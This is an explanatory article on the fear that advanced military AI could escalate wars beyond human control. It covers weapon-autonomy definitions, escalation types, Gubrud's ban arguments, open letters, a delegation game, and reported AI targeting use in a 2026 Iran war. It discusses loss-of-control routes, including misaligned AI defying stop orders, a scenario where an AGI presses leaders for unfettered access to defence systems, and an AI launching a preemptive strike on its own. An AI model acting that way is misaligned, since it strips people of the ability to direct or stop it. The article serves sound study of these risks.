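# The fear that human-level or superhuman military AI would escalate wars beyond human control

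## Autonomous weapons, machine intelligence and escalation defined

Armed forces already field weapons that select and attack some targets without a person approving each one, along with software that advises officers on what to strike. Some people fear that once military AI thinks as well as humans do, or better, rival states will let it act unsupervised, and that fighting could then grow in ways no one chose and no one can stop. No such AI exists yet. The argument combines autonomy (how much authority a machine has), intelligence (how well it thinks) and escalation (how a conflict gets worse). These ideas are easily confused, and many disputes about military AI are about what the terms mean.

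### What makes a weapon autonomous

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually start with the definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ..." To engage a target is to use force against it. The definition dates from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but this makes little difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

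The test depends on what the person does, regardless of how the machine is built. A remotely piloted drone therefore fails it, even if it flies parts of its route by itself, because someone at a screen chooses the target and fires. Operating a single small strike drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, according to CSIS, including the pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

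The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The weapon may track and rank those targets and steer itself to them. If an officer fires a homing missile at a particular formation of enemy tanks, the missile is semi-autonomous. The same missile is autonomous if the officer sends it to look for any tank of a certain model, because a type of target does not count as a specific group.

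Automatic defences are an awkward case. Many warships carry a gun for shooting down incoming missiles. Its radar picks up a fast object, its computer compares the object's course and speed with limits set by the crew, and the gun fires unless somebody stops it. A missile that travels at 300 metres a second and first shows up 25 kilometres away leaves a little over 80 seconds for this sequence. Under the Department of Defense's definition, the gun is an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and from three again before they enter service. The department exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and occupied bases, provided they fire only at objects, not people, and only to stop attacks that come too fast or in too great a number.

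Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, would call the ship's gun automatic rather than autonomous, because it sits on a fixed mount and repeats pre-programmed actions against inanimate targets, within tight limits of time and place. They reserve "autonomous" for systems that will operate for long periods in open, changing surroundings and attack people as well as things. They admit to a large grey area, which includes defences that automatically shoot back at the source of incoming fire. Their 2017 statement that autonomous weapons were not yet operational is therefore consistent with navies having used such guns for decades. For questions of escalation, the American definition has the advantage of marking the point at which a person stops choosing targets. But it omits the features Altmann and Sauer list, which are what make a ship's gun fairly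 unalarming.

There is no universally shared definition of autonomous weapons. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) found no agreed definition in use in international forums in March 2026, though a UN expert group has since agreed on a working description. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's drive to put AI into its weapons has exposed how little agreement there is on the term.

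People who write about control often talk of a "loop" instead. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself while a person watches and can call it off. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. These are ways of using a weapon more than kinds of weapon, and one machine may offer several. In American policy, a weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous, and its operators must be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." Whether they can depends on how much time they have, since a sailor with 80 seconds may be able to intervene but one with half a second is effectively out of the loop.

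### Who decides, and how well

A weapon's autonomy is how much authority it has, in place of a person, to decide what to attack. Its intelligence is how good its judgement is. Either can be high while the other is low.

A landmine needs no operator once it is in the ground, and it has no intelligence. It detonates when enough pressure is applied to its plate, whether by a soldier or a child. The Department of Defense explicitly excludes mines from its directive, although they fit the wording fairly well, and it also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. The ship's gun has the authority to fire under supervision and one narrow skill. It can predict where a missile will be in two seconds better than any gunner could, but it cannot determine whether a war has started.

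An AI planning adviser, by contrast, may read thousands of reports, compare plans and propose targets with great skill, but it cannot fire anything. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends targets or courses of action while a person formally decides. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which CSIS describes as built for intelligence and targeting, is a real but more modest example. A superhuman AI commander with authority to fire is hypothetical. It would run an air and naval campaign better than any human staff, revise the plan as the enemy reacted, and order the strikes itself.

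Turning an AI adviser into a commander is easier than it looks, because it requires no new airframe or explosive. As Altmann and Sauer say, implementing autonomy comes down to software, and where the software is already good enough, a change of orders may be enough. This is why CSIS wants the official definition to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets, including a program that runs only on a server and commands other weapons. Even this wider definition would cover an AI adviser only if the officer it advises had stopped making the decisions.

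Writers on both sides blur the distinction between autonomy and intelligence. CSIS reports that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, meaning one that receives a goal and then works out the route, the target and the method of attack. That requires a fair amount of intelligence. A much simpler drone that dives at the first vehicle its camera recognises inside a set area would already meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

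The fear concerns two levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all such tasks. Both definitions require breadth, which ship's guns and chess programs lack. Today's general-purpose AI comes closer to having it. It is based on large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text and which can then do work in law, programming or military planning. A machine could run an air campaign better than any living general without being AGI, and that narrower skill would be enough for some of the dangers. A machine at any level of intelligence has authority only if someone hands it over or the machine takes it.

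### How conflicts escalate

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. One side's judgment is enough because what one army considers routine, another may take for the start of a bigger war. Intensity covers heavier weapons and more frequent attacks, while scope covers new territory, countries and kinds of target. Altmann and Sauer single out two thresholds, the one from peace to war and the one within a war to a higher level of violence, especially from conventional to nuclear weapons.

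In deliberate escalation, the simplest kind, leaders understand the step they are taking. In early 1917 Germany began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning, including neutral ones. Its leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war, but they gambled, wrongly, that Britain would starve first.

Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the effect on the other side. In October 1950, for example, American-led forces crossed the 38th parallel from South Korea into North Korea. The United States wanted to destroy the North Korean army and discounted Chinese warnings. China saw a hostile army approaching its border, and within weeks hundreds of thousands of Chinese troops had joined the war.

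Accidental escalation starts with an act that no one in authority intended. On the night of August 24, 1940, German bombers that had lost their way hit central London, which Hitler had put off limits. Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the following night, and in September the German air force began bombing London heavily. The stray bombs were not the only reason for this change.

Autonomous weapons fit this scheme imperfectly. A malfunction belongs in the same category as the lost bombers. The Department of Defense calls the resulting event an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, and it lists software errors, jamming and decoys among the causes of failure. An unintended engagement becomes escalation only if someone on the other side considers it a serious step. An AI commander that a government has authorised to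 fire could also widen a war because its calculations favour doing so. By the definition above, this is accidental escalation, because no person in authority intended the result. Unlike a navigational error, however, it followed from the machine's plan, and an investigator might find no fault.

### Stability in crises and in arms races

Cold War analysts also asked whether a new weapon's existence made war more likely, whatever its owners intended. They had two things in mind, which Altmann and Sauer define using a 1985 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress.

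Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. The agency, writing about nuclear forces, called weapons destabilising if in a crisis they would "add significant incentives to initiate a nuclear attack", especially a quick one, before leaders have had time to gather reliable information and weigh their options. The standard example is a missile with several warheads that can hit different targets. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles, all in silos, and two warheads will reliably destroy one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys 50 enemy missiles and has none left. If each carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 100 with only 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. In the second case, each side has good reason to strike first and to suspect the other of thinking the same. Each also has reason to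 launch on warning, relying on whatever its sensors show in the 10 to 30 minutes before enemy warheads arrive. The idea also applies to conventional forces. One aim of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, a product of the end of the Cold War, was to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack.

Arms-race stability concerns the years between crises. It is low when one side's deployment of weapons tends to provoke the other to deploy its own, which then drives the first side to deploy more. Altmann and Sauer stress that the two kinds of stability affect each other. The arms race produced missiles with multiple warheads, which made crises more dangerous, and fear of a first strike in turn pushed states to build nuclear-armed submarines. The two kinds of stability can also move in opposite directions. The submarines added to the arsenals but made crises more stable, because an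 enemy could not easily find and destroy them and so had less to gain from striking first.

### Three ways to be out of control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticises most writing on the subject for never defining control, and defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition is useful for thinking about war because it shifts attention from the machine to what people wanted from it. Two governments might each command perfectly obedient weapons and still fail to keep a border clash small, because neither can manage how the two sides' weapons react to each other. Control also exists at different levels, so an admiral may lose control of a ten-minute engagement while the government keeps control of the war.

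The claim that military AI could get out of control can mean that people are too slow to intervene. In this case, the system does what its designers intended, but its operators do not have the few minutes they would need to understand each action. Chin and colleagues list too little reaction time as one of the ways control fails. Analysts call it a flash war when automated systems on both sides react to one another faster than people can step in.

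"Beyond human control" can also mean that people cannot judge what the system is doing, however long they have. For example, an officer might receive advice to strike forty radar sites tonight, based on more data than any staff could read. The advice may be brilliant, or an enemy may have fed the sensors false signals. The officer can refuse, but refusing would be as much a guess as approving. If the advice is wrong, then in Chin and colleagues' terms the sensing or the decision-making has failed, and no person can tell. "Meaningful human control", a standard that some propose for a treaty, addresses this problem by requiring that people understand each use of force as well as be able to direct it.

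Escalation beyond human control can also mean that the system does not obey when someone who knows what is happening orders it to stop in good time, and the attacks continue. The cause may be as simple as a jammed radio link, or it may be misalignment, a difference between what an AI system aims at and what its developers or users want. Writers on AI safety usually have a misaligned system in mind when they speak of loss of control, a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

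None of the three requires superintelligence. Chin and colleagues argue that AI far below that level can cause people to lose control, even if the AI gains none. People can also lose control of weapons that have no AI. Old landmines stay armed after a war ends, and no one can deactivate them by command.

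## The argument step by step and where it came from

Few of the people who share this fear set it out in full. As an argument for banning autonomous weapons, it runs like this:

1. Military systems will come to match or exceed people at fighting and commanding.
2. Rivalry will push states to let these systems act without waiting for a person.
3. The systems will then raise the level of violence in ways no one chose, because they react to each other too fast, judge badly or pursue aims of their own.
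4. People will be unable to stop this in time.

So escalation will become hard to control.

5. A ban on autonomous weapons would prevent this, and weaker measures would not.

So states should ban autonomous weapons.

Premises 1 to 4 are forecasts, but premise 5 is a claim about policy, so someone can accept all four forecasts and still reject it. For example, Ryan Badman of Harvard and colleagues argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that AI-powered weapons bring unanticipated escalation and erode human oversight, but the remedy in their title is regulation.

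The four forecasts also all have to be true. If someone gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance of all four is about 41%. That is not quite the chance of uncontrollable escalation, which could happen even if one of the forecasts were false, for example if machines never learned to command as well as people do.

### What takes intelligence and what takes only speed

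Premise 1 is the only one directly about how capable the machines are. On a weak reading, it is already true, because a ship's gun can shoot down missiles better than people can. Commanding is much harder because it takes broad judgement about an enemy's plans and the purpose of a battle. A machine that commanded as well as a good general would be close to human-level AI, at least in military matters.

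Rivalry can push states to hand military decisions to machines even without human-level AI. A state will let a machine decide when it is faster than a person and tolerably reliable, and when waiting for a person would mean losing a ship. Human-level or superhuman intelligence would add another motive. If an AI commander wins more battles than the generals do, leaving a decision to a general puts the state at a disadvantage even when there is plenty of time.

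The ways in which military AI might escalate a war differ in how capable the system has to be. Fast interaction requires only speed on both sides. Poor judgement requires, if anything, a lack of intelligence, but a system that commands as well as people could still show it. Such a system could be better than any general at destroying an air force and still misjudge how the enemy government would react to the loss of one particular radar. Human commanders made a mistake of this kind in Korea in 1950. A system that pursues its own aims against its owner's wishes has to plan, and probably has to foresee how its owner will respond.

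When decisions take seconds, people are too late to stop the violence, even if the machine is simple. In a slower conflict, a machine would probably have to be quite capable to mislead or defy its operators for weeks.

Suppose that two hostile neighbours each have an automatic missile defence network of radars, interceptors and some batteries that fire back at the launch site of an incoming missile. No part of either network is more sophisticated than a warship's automatic gun. One night, a faulty radar on one side shows a missile that does not exist, and the network launches interceptors towards the border. The neighbour's radar identifies them as an attack, and its batteries fire at the launch site. These missiles are real, so the first side's batteries fire back. If each exchange takes 40 seconds, 15 have taken place by the time a minister comes to the phone ten minutes later.

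This case has everything the argument needs from premises 2 to 4, with hardly any intelligence involved. But the network cannot move troops, pick new kinds of target or plan for next week. Once it runs out of missiles it stops, and people, who may be furious but have time to think, decide what happens next. Speed alone can put one night's fighting beyond human control, but to take over a whole war, machines would have to keep making plausible decisions after the first salvo, which requires intelligence.

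An AI adviser that is far better at strategy than any general staff but has no connection to a weapon fully satisfies the first premise but, taken literally, not the second, because a person approves every attack. But if both sides have such an adviser, and officers who spend an hour checking its recommendations keep losing to officers who spend a minute, they will stop checking so carefully. This is still a better position than the one with the missile networks, because a government that distrusts its adviser can turn it off immediately and lose only the advice, though it is hard to know when to do so.

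The AI adviser may also ask for more access. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from Marine Corps University Press, contains a scenario in which American AGI achieves nearly a century's worth of scientific progress in 2030, then implores the country's leaders to give it unfettered access to all defence systems. The scenario shows why leaders might agree after the AI's earlier work had done so much good, but it isn't evidence that an AI would make such a request.

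The two cases differ most in how a ban on autonomous weapons would affect them. Such a ban would apply to the missile networks, unless it exempted defences, but not to the adviser, since a person still selects the targets.

### From an airliner to artificial general intelligence

On July 3, 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Mark Gubrud, later a physicist, was then an intern at the Federation of American Scientists in Washington, where his job was to develop arms-control proposals for nanotechnology. In *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* (2016), an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he traces his view of these weapons to that incident. He grants that human error seems to have been decisive, but he also blames excessive reliance on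 complex automation by people who had little time and uncertain warnings. He calls this the classic pattern for an accidental war. One of his first proposals was to ban machines from deciding to kill. Military people angrily told him that nobody would even consider letting machines do that.

The *Vincennes* is an odd starting point for such a ban, because the ship's captain gave the order to fire, so a rule requiring a human decision would not have prevented the shooting. The incident is better evidence that people decide badly under time pressure from machines, which is also the danger with the adviser.

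Gubrud had most of the argument in place by the time of his paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which is also an early source of the term "artificial general intelligence". Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularized the term in the 2000s, recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that his colleague Shane Legg suggested it to him, and that he learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

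Gubrud meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where the work would otherwise need a human mind. It does not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. His examples include running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. He defined it by whether the machine can replace a person because he thought that people restrained war. Even in the Cold War, weapons engineers got tired and went home, everyone made mistakes, and populations resisted "being herded into senseless wars". The danger in this passage comes from machines that obey. Once they do all this work, he argued, a government has a war machine that it can order into action "without delay or resistance".

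Gubrud argued that decision times would shrink, mainly because of assemblers, hypothetical devices that build things molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. He suggested that building a copy might take as little as 15 minutes. At that rate a country's stock would double four times an hour, so a rival that started one hour late would be behind by a factor of 16. A government that discovered such a build-up would have no time to debate how to respond.

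The weapons would then make matters worse. Gubrud imagined oceans and orbits so full of small weapons that each side's were always close to the other's. The more weapons there are, the closer the nearest enemy is and the less time a strike takes. An attacker can send out a coded order in advance so that all its weapons fire at the same instant. The victim can program its own to fire back automatically, but a warning has to reach them first, and even at the speed of light it needs a hundredth of a second to cross 3,000 kilometres. If nearby enemy weapons can hit faster than that, they can destroy distant parts of the fleet before the warning arrives. Each side therefore gains by striking first, even if the other has automated its response.

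Both assemblers and these oceans remain hypothetical. Gubrud thought that AI alone might lead to "essentially the same dilemmas", because a fully automated industry can also build more of itself. But he conceded that it would probably do so much more slowly, and the doubling argument is much weaker if governments have months to respond. His point about warning time does not depend on assemblers. He took it from the late 1950s, when intercontinental missiles left commanders of air and missile bases with only minutes to react.

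He also discussed the possibility that machines would improve themselves beyond human understanding and escape control. He was more frightened by the prospect of such a technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself", with people caught in the crossfire. So the fear of superhuman military AI was there in 1997, but he blamed the division of the world into armed states. He therefore wanted a ban on weapons in orbit, nuclear disarmament, intrusive inspections and eventually an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime". The paper does not propose a ban on autonomous weapons, even though he had thought of one years before.

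### The call for a ban

Altmann and Gubrud published the proposal in *Anticipating military nanotechnology* (2004). They observed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted computers that could learn and decide by themselves in new situations. They called for a ban on autonomous "killer robots" and wrote that a human should decide when a weapon attacks a target.

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund, went further in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005). He wrote that states would ideally ban all reusable armed vehicles without a crew. He included remotely controlled vehicles because a state could deploy them in large numbers and later secretly switch them to autonomous operation, which an inspector could hardly detect from outside. Under this ban, the United States would have had to take the missiles off its Predator drones. If states would not accept it, Altmann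 wanted at least a human in the loop for the release of weapons. He also expected battle-management and strategy-planning systems that would reason much as people do, with growing autonomy. He recommended limits in seven areas, but none covers such systems, so even this early proposal left out AI that advises commanders.

Altmann co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and Human Rights Watch began organising the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012. The legal question at the time was whether a machine could tell soldiers from civilians, but Gubrud thought a treaty did not depend on the answer. In *How can we limit the threat posed by military robotics?*, written after the Pentagon's 2012 directive, he argued that supporters of a ban did not have to show that autonomous weapons were illegal, only that they threatened human and global security and that arms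 control could help. He expected that a robot soldier would need human-like AI to cope with complex surroundings full of people, and that efforts to create it would take the next two decades.

Gubrud's *Stopping killer robots* (2014), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, urged opponents to stress the threat to world peace as well as the offence to human dignity. In a passage that Payne (2014) excerpted on Robohub, Gubrud noted that automated systems already helped to plan campaigns and that people sometimes "march to orders generated by machines". He asked how humans could stay in control if machines acted with superhuman speed "and perhaps even superhuman intelligence". His argument depends on superhuman speed, and he presents superhuman intelligence only as a further possibility.

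In his 2016 essay, Gubrud argued for a ban on autonomous weapons on grounds of survival. He considered it "endlessly debatable" whether the weapons would kill more or fewer civilians if everything else stayed the same, but he expected them to drive an arms race among the nuclear powers. In several Cold War crises, the outcome had depended on one or a few people who decided not to take the next step toward war. Machines, by contrast, execute their programs, and they also do things no one expected. Gubrud worried most that rival teams would design competing systems in secret, so nobody could test how the systems interact before a crisis. Such networks could start a war by accident and then escalate it, while people remained "nominally still in command".

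Gubrud rejected the film version of this fear, in which an evil machine wants to destroy humanity for reasons of its own. "In reality, the threat comes from within us," he wrote. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* likewise tells readers not to think of self-aware "Terminator" robots that conspire to take over. Gubrud's argument needs only two of the routes in premise 3, fast interaction and machine error. It holds even if no AI ever has aims of its own, though it gives no reason to think that none will.

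Gubrud chose a ban partly for tactical reasons. Most people disliked the idea of killer robots, so he thought the arms race might be stopped at the "bright red line" of letting machines decide to kill. He also argued that anything weaker would fail. Paul Scharre, who helped design the Pentagon's directive, had suggested that states negotiate "rules of the road" for autonomous systems and keep people in the networks as fail-safes. Gubrud replied that people would find it hard to stay calm while their machines reported an attack, and that fighting might have started before anyone could identify a false alarm. He added that if states could not agree on a simple, verified ban, they were less likely to agree on complicated rules.

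The reply about fail-safes is strong, and the *Vincennes* incident supports it. The reply about rules is weaker, because a ban is simpler to write down but would require states to give up more. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on detailed rules to prevent incidents between their ships at sea, without either having to give up a ship. Gubrud called a ban "probably an essential step" but not a complete solution, which is a weaker claim than premise 5 requires.

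Scharre shares much of this worry, and his 2016 disagreement with Gubrud was mostly about the remedy. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a "battlefield singularity", in which war moves too fast for humans to control and large-scale fighting is left to machines. He credited the idea to Chinese scholars. According to a summary by Rodriguez, his interviewer, he expects the shift to take decades.

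### What researchers and founders signed

Thousands of AI researchers had also asked for a ban by then, but for different reasons. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) on July 28 at the opening of a major AI conference. By mid-January 2016, according to Stop Killer Robots, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed it.

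The signers believed that autonomous weapons were feasible within years. If any major power pushed ahead, they expected a "virtually inevitable" global arms race in which autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They reasoned that a nuclear bomb needs expensive, hard-to-get materials, but an armed quadcopter that hunts for people of a certain description does not. Every significant military power could therefore mass-produce such weapons, which would sooner or later appear on the black market and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signers listed assassinations and the selective killing of an ethnic group among the likely uses. They also mentioned the argument that machines make it easier to go to war by sparing the owner's soldiers.

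They did not mention superintelligence or human-level AI, although the institute has linked the two issues elsewhere. They also did not mention wars escalating beyond human control. In each misuse they listed, the weapon does what its owner wants. The letter and the argument both warn about rivalry and call for a ban, but the danger the letter describes is cheap weapons reaching people who would misuse them. The signers wanted to ban "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". On a plain reading, that leaves out the missile defence network because it is defensive and the adviser because it is not a weapon.

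Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who announced the letter, wrote *What if* (2015) for a World Economic Forum session that year on what would happen if machine intelligence advanced beyond its creators' control. The topic gave him an obvious opportunity to discuss superintelligence, but he wrote about flying robots as small as insects, each with a one-gram explosive charge that could pierce a skull. Larger vehicles would carry them into battle by the million. He expected AI to give autonomous weapons "superior tactical and strategic capabilities", but he worried about the people who would use them.

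The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) came from company founders. IEEE Spectrum counted 116 of them in 26 countries, including Elon Musk of SpaceX and Mustafa Suleyman of the AI company DeepMind. The letter was meant for the opening day of a new UN expert group on autonomous weapons, but the meeting did not take place because a few states had not paid their contributions. This letter is closer to the fear of uncontrolled escalation. The founders warned of armed conflict "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend", and of weapons that hackers could turn to other purposes. Again, there is no mention of superintelligence. The letter also does not use the word "ban" and asks governments only to "find a way to protect us all", but Fortune (2017) pointed out that the press release said the group wanted an international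 ban.

Two weeks later, Musk voiced a much stronger version on his own. In Twitter posts reported by Gajanan (2017), he called national competition for superiority in AI the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that an AI might start the war instead of a country's leaders, "if it decides that a preemptive strike is most probable path to victory". Such an AI would need no goal except winning. It would need the authority to launch an attack, which a government would be unlikely to grant unless it trusted the machine's strategic judgement more than its own.

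## Why armed forces might hand decisions to machines

In 2007 the Pentagon published a roadmap for unmanned systems, quoted by Altmann and Sauer, whose ultimate goal for the systems' computers was to replace human operators with a machine of "equal or superior thinking speed". The planners also listed reliably attacking the right target as one of the main technical problems. Almost two decades later, machines are much faster than any operator but still have trouble attacking the right target reliably.

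### What military AI can do in late 2026

AI can already fly a fighter well. In 2020 a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five in a simulator. In 2023 the US Air Force had AI fly a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. Altmann and Sauer point out that a fighter without a crew can also make turns that no pilot could endure. But in both tests the AI faced a single opponent and did not have to identify it as hostile. In a real air battle it would have to cope with jamming and decoys, and tell enemy aircraft from airliners.

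In cyber operations, AI can do most of an attacker's work. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations. It believed the Chinese state was behind the hackers, and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Some of the passwords Claude reported stealing did not work. Models have since become considerably better at this kind of task.

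AI also does a large part of the planning for air strikes. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, electronic communications and other data into one map of the battlefield. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven also works out which friendly unit is best placed to hit a target and suggests a route of attack and munitions. After a strike, it can review damage reports and draw up a new target list within minutes. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that large language models could not yet suggest strategies or decide on targets by themselves, though Palantir expects their role to grow. The models have improved considerably since then, but no government is known to have put one in command of a campaign.

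Recognising targets is hard because enemies hide them. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. The article also cites Pentagon figures from 2024, when Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts identified 84%. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven has probably improved since, but testing a system on a fixed set of pictures doesn't measure how well it will work against an army that is trying to fool it.

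Premise 1 is already partly true. AI matches or beats people at one-on-one air combat, much of hacking, and the volume of staff work it can handle. On the published evidence, it still lags behind good analysts at finding hidden targets, and nobody has shown that it can command. But premise 2 does not depend on AI being able to command, since rivals may delegate decisions to it for speed alone.

### Why one side's restraint may not last

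Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, described this pressure in March 2016. He said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, and would delegate authority only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how best to compete. Altmann and Sauer take him to mean that the race for speed will inevitably lead to delegation. His words were more tentative, since he also said that the Pentagon had not fully figured the matter out. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Work has also asked how the United States would respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that made bad decisions, but made them faster.

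A simple game shows how strong this pressure could be. Two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to keep human approval for every attack or let machines decide. Higher scores are better, and A's score comes first.

| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps human approval, A scores 3 by doing the same and 4 by delegating. If B delegates, A scores 1 by keeping human approval and 2 by delegating. Either way, A does better by delegating, and so does B, who faces the same choice. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both delegate and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept human approval.

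A promise to keep requiring human approval would not help, because each side would gain a point by breaking it. An agreement would need a way to detect cheating and a penalty larger than that point. If the two states expect to face each other for many years, the penalty could be that the other side starts delegating too. But this threat is weak if a state thinks it could win the first war outright.

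A state that delegates alone scores 4 only if delegation works. If it sometimes shoots down its own aircraft or gets into fights it did not want, these accidents lower its score. At 3.5, delegating is still the better choice when the rival keeps human approval. At 3, the two choices are equal. Below 3, keeping human approval is better, so mutual restraint becomes stable.

If delegating alone scores 2.5, for example, neither state gains by cheating. But each would still delegate if it expected the other to, because it would then score 2 instead of 1, so the outcome depends on how far they trust each other. Suppose A believes that B will hold back with probability p. Holding back then gives A an average score of 3p + 1(1 − p), and delegating gives 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better if p is more than two-thirds. If accidents are so damaging that delegating alone scores only 1.5, holding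 back is better if p is more than two-fifths.

An agreement is therefore easier to maintain when accidents do serious harm, because it only has to persuade each side that the other is probably keeping its word, and doesn't have to punish cheating. Persuading them is still hard with software, because a state could secretly switch remotely controlled vehicles to autonomous operation, as Altmann warned in 2005. The game also suggests that a state that finds serious faults in its own autonomous weapons should tell its rival if the rival's weapons are likely to share them, because a rival that still believes it would score 4 will delegate.

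These calculations keep the score for mutual delegation at 2, assuming that it already accounts for accidents. If it does not, subtracting the same 1.5 points gives a state that delegates against a delegating rival a score of 0.5, which is worse than the 1 it gets by holding back. The states then need no agreement, because each is better off requiring human approval whatever the other does. Nobody knows the real scores, so a government has to act on its own estimates, which before a war are mostly guesswork.

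### Losing control in small steps

Armed forces delegate one task at a time, whereas the game treats delegation as a single choice. In the "battlefield singularity" that Scharre described to 80,000 Hours, machine control begins narrowly with automatic missile defences and grows to cover a whole front. Each side has swarms of thousands of drones that react to what the other side does. People would be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to intervene in a particular attack.

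Such an army would also be organised differently. Armies have squads, platoons and companies because no commander can give separate orders to 10,000 soldiers, but software might be able to. Scharre compares this to a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls, which people would struggle to coordinate but machines might manage. Officers in the chain of command now approve attacks, so an army that had removed most of that chain could not easily restore human approval.

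People could also lose control even if battles don't move at superhuman speed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how, mostly with companies in mind. (Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to head Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) Firms that let AI guide their decisions outpace those that refuse, so the others follow. Once AI sets the pace, people need more AI to keep up. Over time they lose the skills to take back control, and switching the systems off becomes too expensive. Armed forces face a similar pressure, because a force without AI would be outmatched. Authority passes to machines without their seizing it, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

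Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless call AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in command "increasingly essential" for military strength. This fits their argument, because a state that refused the small steps would fall behind. But it means a government cannot learn from their warning which step to refuse.

They probably overstate how hard it is to go back, at least for armed forces. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to have made it obsolete, and brought it back in 2015 for fear that an enemy could interfere with GPS. Unlike most company managers, officers expect an enemy to attack whatever they depend on, so they have a reason to keep old skills.

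### Maven in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 is the best evidence so far of how armed forces use AI under pressure. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), or about one every 86 seconds. Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes (Hudson, 2026, *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*). An officer is supposed to review each target before anyone fires.

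Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, but reports differ on what it does there. Klare writes that the combined system can produce lists of targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. Albergotti describes a more limited role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven to use.

On the first day of the war, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. Most of the dead were children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence did not yet reflect the change. Klare notes that The New York Times reported that investigators had found the United States responsible. The US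 military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility when it changed its targeting procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

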